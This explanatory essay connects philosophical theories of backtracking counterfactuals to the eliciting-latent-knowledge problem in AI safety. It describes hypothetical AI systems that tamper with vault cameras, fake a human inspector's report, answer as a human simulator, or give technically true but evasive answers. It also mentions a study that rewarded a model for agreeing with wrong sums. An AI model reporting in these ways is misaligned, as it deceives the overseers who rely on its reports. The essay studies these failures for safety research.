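# Backtracking counterfactuals and evasive answers about monitored situations

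## What does it mean to ask about a scene that no human inspected?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been the case if something had been different. In "Had the alarm rung, the guard would have woken," the antecedent is "had the alarm rung." To judge such a sentence, people suppose that the antecedent is true and work out what else would have changed. They may leave the past alone and change only the alarm and its consequences. Or they may ask how the alarm would have come to ring, and conclude that somebody would first have had to break a window. Philosophers call this revision of earlier events backtracking. David Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals is the best known, excluded it from the standard reading of such sentences.

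The choice between these readings matters for a problem in AI safety. An AI system that monitors a place may have inferred things about it that no human can see. One way to learn about them is to ask the system what a person would have found if they had gone and looked. If the system is free to backtrack, its answer can be true and still tell the questioner nothing about what happened.

### A vault, a camera and a diamond

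The usual setting for the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond in a room shown by a camera. An AI system operates the building's actuators for stopping robbers, because they are too numerous and intricate for a person to operate.

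The core of that system is a predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The system runs the predictor on many sequences, humans (or a model of their judgments) rate the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

A sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and a person watching the video would still approve because it looks good. More cameras help only up to a point, because a sufficiently complicated plan may defeat them too. Christiano and colleagues treat a human visitor as one more sensor that such a plan could defeat. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

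Yet a predictor that correctly forecasts the picture from a hacked camera must have taken the hacking into account somewhere in its computation. In that sense it has latent knowledge of the hacking, meaning knowledge that does not show in the predicted video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter based its answers on what the predictor had computed, the humans could reject any plan that involved tampering, even if they did not understand how the tampering worked.

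### Direct translation and human simulation

Humans can grade the reporter's answers only where they know the right ones, so the obvious plan is to start training it on easy scenes. In these scenes a weak AI runs the actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens and any attempt at tampering is crude enough to notice. The trainers reward the reporter for correct answers there and hope that it will keep answering correctly in scenes that people cannot follow.

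Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot tell apart, which is why the hope may fail. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The direct translator converts the values that the predictor has inferred for its own variables into values for the human's variables. If the predictor has inferred that the diamond is in a robber's bag, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has inferred. It works out what a human would conclude from the actions and the video alone, and gives that as its answer.

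In the easy scenes, what a human would conclude is also what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score. When the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there and the reporters are asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". When the human markers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher than the direct translator.

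Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it reports what the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. Suppose that the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, and that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training. Then the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. The result for perfect feedback shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how often it would occur. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the agent instead of judging its behaviour alone.

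Researchers have since built tools that resemble a reporter by feeding the internal activations of one language model into another, which describes them in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the descriptions draw on anything beyond the text that the first model had read. On six sets of factual questions, the better of two such tools averaged 64 per cent correct with a Llama model, the same score that the Llama model got from the text alone. With a Ministral model, the tool scored 61 per cent, compared with 68 per cent from the text alone. When the describing model had facts that the examined model lacked, its descriptions tended to include them. As in the vault case, an answer that looks like a report on a model's internal state may instead combine the visible evidence with beliefs from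 another source.

### When the predictor has no diamond in its vocabulary

So far we have asked how to get the direct translator, but that depends on what counts as a correct translation. In the easiest case, this is mostly clear. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is at that point, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. A simple search over the points for the diamond then gives the value of the human's variable.

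A predictor trained only to forecast videos may not represent the world in human concepts. It might model the world as fields in constant flux, with nothing that corresponds to an object that stays the same from one minute to the next, or use abstractions for which people have no words. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. They concede that they have no precise way to specify what a translation into human concepts should do, or even a reason to expect that one exists. For now, they consider only clear cases and set borderline ones aside. If a chair stood untouched for a minute, "yes, it is the same chair" is right, however the predictor represents chairs. If somebody replaced it with a lookalike, "nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong.

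That is a sensible way to do research, but it relies on people recognising the right answer and does not explain what makes it right. The essay *ELK Thought Dump* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) treats this as the central problem, which is to explain what gives the predictor's internal states any meaning. The theorem about honest agents does not explain this, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They acknowledge these assumptions as a limitation.

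One possible repair is to define the question in terms of human experience, so that "is the diamond there?" means "what would a person have found, had they inspected the vault?" We can call this the inspection counterfactual. Answering it requires only a forecast of what people would see and feel in the room, and predictors are built to forecast observations. The predictor therefore needs no variable for diamonds. Unlike human simulation, which predicts what a person would believe from watching the video, the inspection counterfactual concerns what a person would find in the room itself, with the stone or the bare pedestal in front of them. The imagined inspector must be thorough enough to tell a diamond from a fake, which only requires giving them enough time and the right instruments.

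The idea dates back at least to 1710, when the Irish philosopher Berkeley, who held that perceptible things exist only in being perceived, explained what he meant by saying that the table in his study existed while he was out. He meant either that he would perceive it if he were in his study or that some other spirit does perceive it. In his 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that to call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses against it, and asked whether it would be false to call it soft. Anyone who accepts Peirce's account of hardness and answers yes has to appeal to a test that never took place.

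Neither Berkeley's table nor the cotton-wrapped diamond changes because someone is about to examine it. The table, for example, stays in the study whether or not Berkeley is about to come home. This makes counterfactuals about them easy to judge. In a guarded vault, however, the scene may change in response to an expected inspection.

A recent experiment also used questions whose true answers do not depend on who is judging. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small language model to check one-digit sums that a user had proposed. They rewarded it for agreeing with wrong sums, and told it each time how suggestible the evaluator was. Afterwards they told it that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a description it had not seen in training. The model then accepted about 22 per cent of wrong sums, against 48 per cent for a model trained without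 the descriptions, although three of nine training runs showed no real improvement. Harris and colleagues present the method as a way of drawing out latent knowledge, and it does in effect ask a model to answer as it would before a better judge. But it has not yet been tested on questions whose true answers depend on whether the better judge is present.

The question can be given a clear meaning without imagining that someone visited the scene. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. In ordinary scenes, the picture is steady because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays just as steady, but the reason is that the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The proposal avoids the ambiguity of "would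 have found", but it requires an exact account of what explains a model's prediction, which the researchers said they did not yet have.

### The thief who checks the schedule

Suppose the owner of the vault settles on the inspection counterfactual. Every evening, a thief asks a friend in the office that plans the inspections whether one is planned for that night. If so, she stays at home. Otherwise, she comes at ten, feeds the camera an old recording and takes the diamond. One night no inspection is planned. The thief comes, nobody inspects, and by half past ten the diamond is gone. The predictor has inferred all of this. The next morning the owner, who has seen only the video, asks the reporter what he would have found if he had inspected the vault at midnight.

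One answer is "You would have found an empty pedestal." It rests on the assumption that the night went as it did, including the theft, except that the owner was in the doorway at midnight. The thief had left by then, so the owner's arrival would not have changed what was on the pedestal.

Another answer is "You would have found the diamond, because the thief would not have come." This answer depends on how a midnight inspection would have come about. Somebody would have scheduled it, the thief would have heard about it from her friend, and she would have stayed home.

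Someone can give either answer without being mistaken about the thief, the schedule or the diamond. The answer that the pedestal would be empty follows from the interventional reading, in which the antecedent is imposed from outside and everything it does not cause stays the same. The answer that the diamond would be there follows from the backtracking reading, in which the antecedent comes about through changes in its own causes, so the past may differ.

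The owner wanted to know whether he still has a diamond. On another night the schedule is also empty, but the thief has a fever and stays in bed, so the diamond is safe. On the interventional reading, the answer changes to "you would have found the diamond". On the backtracking reading, that is the answer on both nights. The backtracking answer is evasive, meaning that it is true on some reading but the same, or nearly so, whatever actually happened. The clause about the thief does warn the owner that somebody wants to rob his vault, but a reporter that states only what the inspector finds would leave it out. Even with the clause, the owner could not tell the night of the theft from the night of the fever.

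The backtracking reporter is as bad for the owner as the human simulator, which would also have told him on both nights that the diamond was there. But the human simulator's answer is false on the night of the theft, while the backtracking answer is true on a reading the question allows. Requiring truthful answers therefore does not by itself rule out the backtracking answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar robber, who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. They use this example to argue against a proposal to reward reporters for answering early in the predictor's computation. Once the camera is compromised, a bad reporter can already tell that no human will believe there was a theft, so it can answer "not stolen" before working out whether one occurs. The robber responds to the chance of detection, but the reporter is still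 asked directly about the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* instead considers a question about what somebody would have observed, and notes that a sensor nobody installed might also have been tampered with if it had existed.

The 2021 report does not address how to read such sentences. It lists specifying "counterfactuals" among the problems its authors are not working on, because they think it is easier to say what a solution should look like once a concrete situation calls for one. Christiano and colleagues still use counterfactuals in the report. One informal sign they give that a model really knows an answer is that its outputs do better in the real world than they would in "some kind of counterfactual" where a different answer was correct. In an appendix on protecting people from manipulation, they need to compare many ways the future could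 have gone, and they say they have no idea whether this will raise the same philosophical questions as other work on counterfactuals.

Letting the past vary made the answer about the diamond useless, but it gives a sensible answer in other cases. *ELK Thought Dump* takes up the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a predictor registers that somebody has pushed the first domino in a row and that nothing will interfere. It expects the last domino to fall, and surely it knows this. But if someone reached in and held up the last domino while the rest fell as before, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it goes by the first domino. It therefore fails Nozick's test. The essay prefers to read "would" in terms of conditional probability, asking how likely the predictor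 is to expect a fall given that the last domino is standing. A standing last domino is good evidence that nobody pushed the first one, and in that case the predictor would not have expected a fall. On this reading, the predictor can pass the test and count as knowing that the last domino will fall.

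## What is a backtracking counterfactual, and why does Lewis exclude it?

To argue that if the last domino were still standing, the first would not have been touched, is to give a backtracking argument. Lewis (1979) introduced the term in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, using a story borrowed from the philosopher P. B. Downing.

Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. Jim is proud and would never ask for a favour after such a quarrel. If Jim asked Jack for help today, would Jack help him?

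We can easily argue that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would not help. They quarrelled, so Jack is angry, and he turns people down when he is angry. But we can also argue that Jack would help. Jim is too proud to ever ask for help after a quarrel, so for him to ask today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would then be as generous as usual.

Both arguments start from the same antecedent and the same facts but reach opposite conclusions. Jim is too proud to ask for help after the quarrel, so supposing that he asks means changing something else. In the argument that Jack would refuse, the quarrel still happened and Jim acts against his pride for once. In the argument that Jack would help, Jim keeps his pride and there was no quarrel.

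The sentence about the thief has the same form. Yesterday's quarrel stops Jim from asking and also makes Jack unwilling to help. To conclude that Jack would help, we reason back from the request to a peaceful yesterday, and then forward to a good-tempered Jack. In the vault, nobody inspects and the thief comes because the inspection schedule is empty. To conclude that the owner would have found the diamond, we reason back from the imagined inspection to an entry in the schedule, and then forward to a thief who stays at home. Both conclusions leave out the change to the past that they depend on.

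### The standard reading

Lewis thought that the argument from Jim's pride can rightly persuade us, but that we don't stay persuaded. Suppose someone asks whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask Jack for help. We answer that he doesn't, because Jack would refuse him anyway. That answer assumes that they quarrelled, though we had just agreed that if Jim asked, there would have been no quarrel.

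Lewis's explanation is that counterfactuals are vague and that people settle the vagueness differently in different conversations. If Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on whether the speaker gives Caesar modern knowledge or leaves him with Roman knowledge, but nobody should give both answers at once.

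People ordinarily resolve the vagueness in a way that keeps the past the same, which Lewis calls the standard resolution. If Jim asked for help today, yesterday's quarrel would still have happened, and he would somehow have overcome his pride. Under the standard resolution, backtracking arguments are mistaken because they assume that the past causes would have been different. Lewis holds instead that the same causes would have occurred but, for once, without their usual effect.

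Some contexts favour another resolution. When someone argues by backtracking, cooperative listeners switch to a reading on which the speaker could be right, then gradually return to the usual one when the switch is no longer needed. The wording often marks the switch. "There would have been no quarrel" sounds odd, while "there would have to have been no quarrel" sounds natural. Lewis admits that he deliberately used this construction when telling the story to lead his readers into backtracking.

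Lewis calls a counterfactual backtracking if it says that the past would have been different and is true under the special resolution but false under the standard one. Out of context, such a sentence is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Lewis accepts that it can be true when people backtrack, but he sets that reading aside because he wants to study an asymmetry between past and future that shows up clearly only without it. If he were typing different words today, there would be different words on the page tomorrow, but nothing comparably clear follows about yesterday. He hoped that this asymmetry would explain why causes come before their effects, and why people think of the future as open and the past as fixed.

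The owner's question about midnight does not contain "have to have" and comes with no argument about the thief's habits, so on Lewis's account he is asking it in the standard sense. In that sense, "you would have found the diamond" is false on the night of the theft. Even so, he might well accept the answer if it came with an explanation that the thief would have had to hear about the inspection first, because cooperative listeners accommodate speakers in this way.

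### Nixon and the button

Lewis explains the standard resolution using possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might have been. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds that make the antecedent true and are otherwise most similar to the actual world. Lewis therefore has to specify which respects of similarity count.

The philosopher Kit Fine raised an objection that forced Lewis to answer this. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, everything was in working order, and nobody could stop the missiles. If he had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire seems far more similar to ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. If we go by similarity, the counterfactual appears false.

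Lewis replied by comparing the candidate worlds. He assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that obey the same laws are exactly alike either always or never.

In the world Lewis wants to count as closest, everything matches the actual world exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain and he presses it. Events then follow the actual laws, and the missiles fly. Lewis calls the extra firing a small miracle, by which he means only that it breaks the laws of the actual world.

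A world that obeys our laws throughout would need no miracle. Under determinism, however, it would have to differ from ours at every earlier moment, and the differences might not shrink as we go further back. Using such worlds to evaluate counterfactuals would permit backtracking without limit. Lewis adds, following the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that it would make counterfactuals useless, because people know far too little to work out which ones are true.

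In Fine's world, a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. Afterwards, that world resembles ours only approximately, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the click is on a tape and there is less gin in his bottle. An exact match would require wiping the fingerprints, correcting the tape, changing Nixon's memories and bringing back the light that has already left through the window. Each of these changes would violate the laws of nature in a different way, and together they would make up a very large miracle.

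For the holocaust world to count as closest, Lewis needs an order of priorities:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The world with the perfect cover-up fails on the first priority, and the world with no miracles fails on the second. Fine's world matches ours exactly for no longer than the holocaust world does, and it needs an extra small miracle, so it fails on the third. Its one advantage, being at peace like ours, counts only under the fourth.

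The same priorities settle the owner's question. Suppose he lives next to the vault. In one world, a few neurons fire in his brain shortly before midnight, and he goes to look. The thief came at ten, as she actually did, so the pedestal is empty. In another world, the neurons fire that afternoon in the brain of whoever plans the inspections. That person schedules an inspection, the thief stays at home, and the owner finds his diamond. Each world needs one small miracle, but the first counts as closer because it matches the actual world for several hours longer, and the diamond's safety in the second doesn't change that.

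A small miracle resembles the interventions in Judea Pearl's causal models, where somebody sets a variable from outside. *Of Miracles and Interventions* contrasts Lewis's proposal with that of James Woodward, who evaluates such counterfactuals by imagining an intervention. Because an intervention is already a causal notion, Woodward cannot use it to explain causation in non-causal terms. Lewis hoped to give such an explanation, so he needed a device he could describe without mentioning causes.

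### How much of the past stays fixed?

Lewis also gives a simpler rule, Analysis 1. We keep the actual past until shortly before the antecedent, change no more than the antecedent requires, and see what happens when the actual laws run from there. The words "shortly before" allow for what Lewis calls the transition period, in which the past may differ.

Lewis accepts that the immediate past can depend counterfactually on the present. His example is a match lying still, a foot away from the striking surface. If somebody had struck it at noon, it would have had to travel that foot first. If the past had been exactly as it actually was until noon, the match would have had to cover the distance in no time. Lewis hopes that the transition could usually happen in several ways, so that few detailed claims about how the last moments would have differed are true.

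Frank Jackson held the past fixed more strictly than Lewis did. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, describes Jackson's theory as evaluating a counterfactual about later times at worlds that are exactly like ours up to the time of the antecedent and obey our laws afterwards. For counterfactuals about earlier times, Jackson instead uses worlds that match ours after the antecedent and obey our laws before it.

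Bennett objects to Jackson's theory with the example of Adlai Stevenson, who lost the 1952 US presidential election to Dwight Eisenhower. Suppose that Stevenson had been president in February 1953. On Jackson's theory, Eisenhower would still have been president in January, so Stevenson's obituaries would have called him Eisenhower's successor. That is absurd, because Stevenson would have become president by beating Eisenhower in November.

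The transition period lets Lewis avoid this result, because a small miracle that makes Stevenson president has to come before the election. But it also makes "if Stevenson had been president in February, he would have won in November" true on the standard reading. Bennett points out that this is the kind of definite claim about the past that Lewis hoped to avoid. Some transitions are much longer. If twice as many Jews had lived in Germany in 1933, the population would have had to diverge from its actual course many years earlier, because only a large miracle could double it overnight. So how much of the past stays fixed depends on how long the antecedent would have taken to come about. If the owner lives next door, the transition takes a few minutes, but an inspection that takes a day to arrange could push the start of the transition back to before the theft.

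The preference for a late change causes a different problem when the antecedent does not say exactly when something happened. The philosopher John Pollock left his coat in a cloakroom, and nobody took it, though somebody could have taken it last night or this morning. Lewis's priorities imply that if the coat had been gone by noon, it would have been taken this morning, because a later theft preserves more of the actual past. Bennett finds this plainly wrong, since a theft last night was just as likely.

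An obvious repair, which Schwarz discusses in *A fork time puzzle*, is to let the imagined history diverge from the actual one before the period described by the antecedent begins. He calls the moment of divergence the fork time. In his version of the story, the coat could have been stolen on two occasions during one night, and the fork time comes before both.

An early fork, however, can allow backtracking again. Suppose we ask whether Jack would have helped if Jim had asked him yesterday morning or today. The intuitive answer is no, because a request today would have come after the quarrel. But if the imagined history forks yesterday morning, the quarrel need not happen in it. An early fork also undermines an inference that looks indisputable. If there were only two occasions for a theft that night, and a theft on either would have had a certain result, then a theft that night would have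 had that result. This no longer follows if the fork for "that night" comes earlier than the fork for the second occasion. Schwarz ends by saying that he does not know what to think.

His puzzle also illustrates the two answers about the diamond. If the fork comes just before midnight, the theft still happens, but if it comes in the afternoon, the thief has time to hear about the inspection. Schwarz observes that moving the fork back is often enough to produce a backtracking reading.

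### Holding the present fixed instead

Bennett had once used Downing's story to argue for Lewis's position, but by 1984 he thought that he and others had been careless. In his version, Mr D'Arcy is too proud to ask Elizabeth for a favour after their quarrel, and Elizabeth is too angry to grant one. The argument that she would refuse takes account of her anger but ignores his pride, while the argument that she would agree does the reverse. Bennett writes that the two arguments conflict because we change our minds about which facts to respect, not because we reason backwards in time.

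Bennett makes the same reply to another example, which he found in Jackson. In the example, if I jumped out of that window, I would be killed. But I am careful, so if I jumped I would first have put up a safety net, and I would live. Bennett replies that if we may sometimes ignore the absence of a net, we may equally ignore the height of the window. Then "I would be killed" and "I would not be killed" conflict, although nobody has reasoned about the past.

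Bennett proposed a theory that treats the two directions of time alike and, like the theories of several later philosophers, allows no miracles. On this theory, we find the worlds where the antecedent is true that are closest to ours at the time it describes, then apply the actual laws forwards and backwards from there. In the closest worlds where D'Arcy asks Elizabeth for a favour today, she is still angry, so she refuses. Working backwards, we will probably find that he has forgotten the quarrel or that she falsely remembers one. We never reach a world where there was no quarrel yesterday and Elizabeth grants the favour.

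In the vault case, this would give the owner what he wants, even though the past may change. The pedestal is empty at midnight. If we add the owner to the doorway and leave the rest of the room as it is, he finds the pedestal empty. Any history the laws then require must lead to a room with the owner in the doorway and nothing on the pedestal.

The answer depends, though, on which version of midnight is closest to the actual one. Bennett acknowledges a general difficulty in deciding whether, when we suppose that something false is true, we should change only that fact or also the facts connected with it. If we change only that fact, we just put the owner in the doorway. If we change the connected facts too, we also write an inspection into the schedule on the office wall. We might then go on to put the thief in her bed and the diamond on its pedestal, which brings back the evasive answer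 without any mention of the past. In a note added in 2011, Bennett called his 1984 theory "certainly false" and referred readers to his later book for the reasons.

### The egg that nobody cracked

None of Lewis's four priorities mentions earlier or later times. If matching the actual future exactly took no larger a miracle than matching the actual past, the two kinds of match would count equally. Lewis therefore has to explain the asymmetry by a fact about the world. A small miracle is enough to leave the actual course of events, but only a huge one could rejoin it. He suggests this is because every event leaves a great many traces, and any of countless combinations of them would be enough, given the laws, to settle that the event took place. To rejoin the actual course without the event, a world would have to break the link between the event and every one of those combinations.

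Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this is wrong for many ordinary events. At eight o'clock Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and at five past it is cooked. Lewis would say that the closest world in which she does not crack it is one where a few neurons fire before eight and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. This world matches ours before eight and differs afterwards.

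To construct a rival world, Elga starts with the actual state of the world at five past eight, moves a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws backwards to find the past that this altered state would have had. After five past eight, his world matches ours exactly. Lewis would expect Gretta to have cracked the egg in that world too, because there are so many traces of it at five past eight. She remembers cracking the egg, bits of it are stuck to the pan, and a neighbour may even have filmed her.

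We can see why the egg is never cracked in this world by picturing the actual five minutes in reverse. The egg gives its heat back to the pan and becomes raw. Vibrations in the metal and waves in the air converge on it from all sides at the same moment and throw it up into its shell. The laws allow this, but it requires a vast number of molecules to move in almost perfect coordination. Only a tiny fraction of the microscopic arrangements that look like that cooked egg in that pan would produce this behaviour. They are scattered so thinly among the rest that nearly any small change to one of them destroys the coordination.

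Moving a few molecules in the pan can be such a change. They strike their neighbours differently, and the disturbance spreads through the metal and into the air. The waves never converge, so the egg stays where it is. Further back in time, it cools and then rots.

Described forward in time, this world has a bizarre history. Long ago a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan. It gradually became fresher and warmer, and by five past eight it looked exactly like a freshly fried egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's film are both false and arose through similar coincidences. But this world contains only one small miracle, and it matches ours exactly from five past eight onwards. If that is right, Lewis's priorities give no reason to prefer the world where she puts the egg away. Elga expects the same result for milk mixing into coffee, glass shattering, water boiling and balloons popping.

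His argument assumes Newtonian mechanics for simplicity, though he thinks it carries over to more sophisticated deterministic laws. The argument also seems to be a problem for Bennett's 1984 theory, which runs the laws backwards from a slightly altered present and so may arrive at equally strange histories.

There are at least two ways to exclude the self-assembling egg. The best-known alternative to Lewis's explanation comes from the philosopher David Albert. As *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2022) describes it, Albert adds a fundamental law, the past hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, that is, a highly ordered one. He holds this law fixed when he evaluates counterfactuals, and a past in which rotten slime turns into a fresh egg does not lead back to such a beginning. One could also keep Lewis's approach but treat a world as less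 similar to ours if it violates the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase. With either change, Lewis's four priorities alone no longer explain the direction of time.

This is a serious problem for what Lewis wanted to explain, but it makes little difference to the example of the owner. Elga's example works because its antecedent removes an event, and a small disturbance can easily ruin a delicately coordinated process. It is much harder for a small disturbance to add an event. If we moved a few molecules in the vault at five past midnight and ran the laws backwards, we could hardly expect to find the owner standing in the doorway at midnight. "If the thief had not taken the diamond, it would still be there" is more vulnerable to Elga's objection, since there may be a world where she never took the diamond but it is in her bag anyway.

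The owner can also adopt Analysis 1 as a rule, without deriving it from anything. Lewis was not satisfied with the rule because it cannot handle suppositions about no particular time, such as what would happen if kangaroos had no tails, and because it rules out time travel and backward causation in advance. Neither problem matters to someone who wants to know what was on a pedestal at midnight. Lewis called the rule "an instructive error, not a dead loss" and thought it worked well in ordinary cases.

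Still, a rule that someone simply adopts needs more justification than results that sound right. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects that philosophers can always reverse-engineer a method until it matches their intuitions. She thinks they should first say what they need counterfactuals for. Suppose your friend Clare meets you at a café as planned. If she had failed to turn up, you would probably have received a text explaining why, because some mishap would have kept her away. This reasoning is backtracking, and it is sensible if the aim is to work out what else would probably be true if Clare were missing. Fernandes distinguishes this use from using counterfactuals to decide what to do, and argues that no single relation can serve both.

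The owner, too, is looking for evidence, but he wants it about the night that actually happened.

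## Why do some philosophers, and many ordinary speakers, backtrack?

Lewis holds the past fixed by letting a few neurons fire in violation of the laws of nature, which some philosophers find unacceptable. Suppose the laws are deterministic, so that the laws and the state of the world long ago together determine everything that happens later, including that the owner of the vault stayed in bed at midnight. If he had gone to inspect the vault instead, either some law would have failed, or the world would already have been different long ago and at every moment since.

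Philosophers who think the past would have been different are backtracking, in a sense. Whether their view supports a reporter that answers "the thief would not have come" depends on how different they think the past would have been.

### The price of a miracle

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents the dilemma as an argument about an ordinary person in a deterministic world who does not blink at a certain moment. It has three premises:

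1. Past: some complete truth about an early stretch of history would still have been true if she had blinked.
2. Laws: every true law of nature would still have been true if she had blinked.
3. Closure: whatever follows from things that would have been true if she had blinked would also have been true.

Under determinism, the early stretch of history and the laws together entail every truth, including that she did not blink. So if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. Dorr calls this conclusion Triviality because it means every actual truth would still have been true if she had blinked.

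One could accept Triviality on the ground that everyone tacitly assumes determinism is false. Dorr replies that people are good at judging counterfactuals about simple deterministic set-ups, such as which dominoes in a pattern would ring a bell if they fell. The argument also doesn't need Closure in full. A weaker principle that covers only possible antecedents, such as blinking, is enough, and it avoids the odd results Closure has when the antecedent is impossible. For example, it is arguably impossible for Dorr to be a poached egg, and the impossible entails everything, so Closure implies that everything would have been true if he were one.

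Of the two remaining principles, Lewis gives up Laws and Dorr gives up Past. Dorr's main reason is the case of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, which is in fact true. In a public debate, his opponent Nancy maintains that the law has isolated exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. If the distant past would have been exactly the same with a glass there, the law would have had an exception. It follows that if we had given Frank some water, Nancy would have been right and his life's work would have been a mistake, which is very hard to believe.

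The oddity also affects what Frank and Nancy should feel and do. It makes little sense to regret an act while believing that things would have been worse without it. So whenever Frank does something foolish, he can console himself that otherwise he would have wasted his career. Nancy is worse off if Frank convinces her but she still wishes she had been right. If she decides by asking what would happen if she took each option, she will favour whichever option she expects not to take, because the law would have failed if she had taken it. So whenever she leans towards one option, she has a reason to take the other. This part of the argument depends on causal decision theory, according to which people should choose by such counterfactuals. Some philosophers reject that theory.

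Dorr thinks a defender of Lewis can't turn the example round by imagining somebody who has staked a career on a fact about the early universe. A fact about the early universe that rules out a glass of water in a particular debate would have to specify the distances between a vast number of particles to an absurd number of decimal places, and nobody could formulate it. The nearest we can get is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the law, entail that there is no glass on this lectern during this debate. A glass of water would have ruined her career, but that is hardly surprising given her priorities. The argument for keeping the laws therefore relies on their being much simpler than the past.

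Other philosophers have gone further than Dorr or tried to avoid the choice. Tomkow and Vihvelin endorse backtracking outright in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*. They hold that if determinism is true and the world had been different in any respect at any time, it would have been different in some respect at every moment, past and future. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) tries to keep both the laws and the initial conditions. He observes that when we hold fixed whatever does not causally depend on your choice, it seems true that no law would have been violated had you chosen differently, and also that the universe would have begun in the same way. Under determinism, these claims together entail that you would have chosen as you did, so anyone who accepts both has to deny that the two can be combined.

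### How different would the past have been?

Lewis's objection to worlds without miracles was that they might differ greatly from ours even in the remote past. Dorr answers with a mathematical property of the best deterministic theories in physics, which is that they are continuous. Write Φ(x, p) for the state into which a state p develops after a time x, and d for the distance between two states. Then for any initial state p, any length of time t and any tolerance ε, there is a region around p such that every state p′ in it satisfies

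d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t.

A world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as we like for as long as we like, without any miracle.

Some of these worlds must also diverge from ours at the right moment, so that the owner gets out of bed. Here Dorr uses a point Lewis himself stressed, that small differences tend to grow quickly. For each number on a roulette wheel, the ball should land on it in some of the worlds that stay very close to ours until someone spins the wheel. The same should hold for neurons, whose firing scientists successfully model as a matter of chance. So some worlds should match ours in everything but microscopic detail until shortly before midnight, and in those worlds the owner's neurons should then fire in a pattern that sends him to the vault. Dorr supports this with a conjecture from statistical mechanics. He thinks nobody will prove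 it soon, but he finds the evidence for it strong.

This is enough to preserve how people ordinarily reason about the past. For example, we might say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it might have been the first time in months. This requires assuming that he would still have eaten breakfast on all the other days, but not that every molecule of toast would have been in exactly the same place.

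Dorr's view may seem to make the early universe depend on whether the owner gets up, but this dependence need not be backward causation. Lewis accepts the same kind of dependence during the transition period, as in his example of the match, and few people would call that causation.

On Dorr's account, if the owner had gone to the vault at midnight, particles everywhere would always have been in very slightly different places, but the thief would still have come at ten and taken the diamond. Although Dorr lets the past differ all the way back, he does not recommend what Lewis called backtracking, and he asks readers to take every counterfactual in the paper in the standard sense. An argument against miracles does not justify supposing that there was no thief, which would be a large and recent difference.

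Sometimes, however, the antecedent can't come about through a late and tiny change. Suppose everyone in the line of succession was in Washington yesterday afternoon. The big comets are all so far away that, for one to have hit the city then, it would have had to be on a different course for weeks or perhaps years. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, the authorities would have evacuated the city, and the United States would still have a president. If we ignored the comet's earlier course, we would conclude instead that the country would have been left without one.

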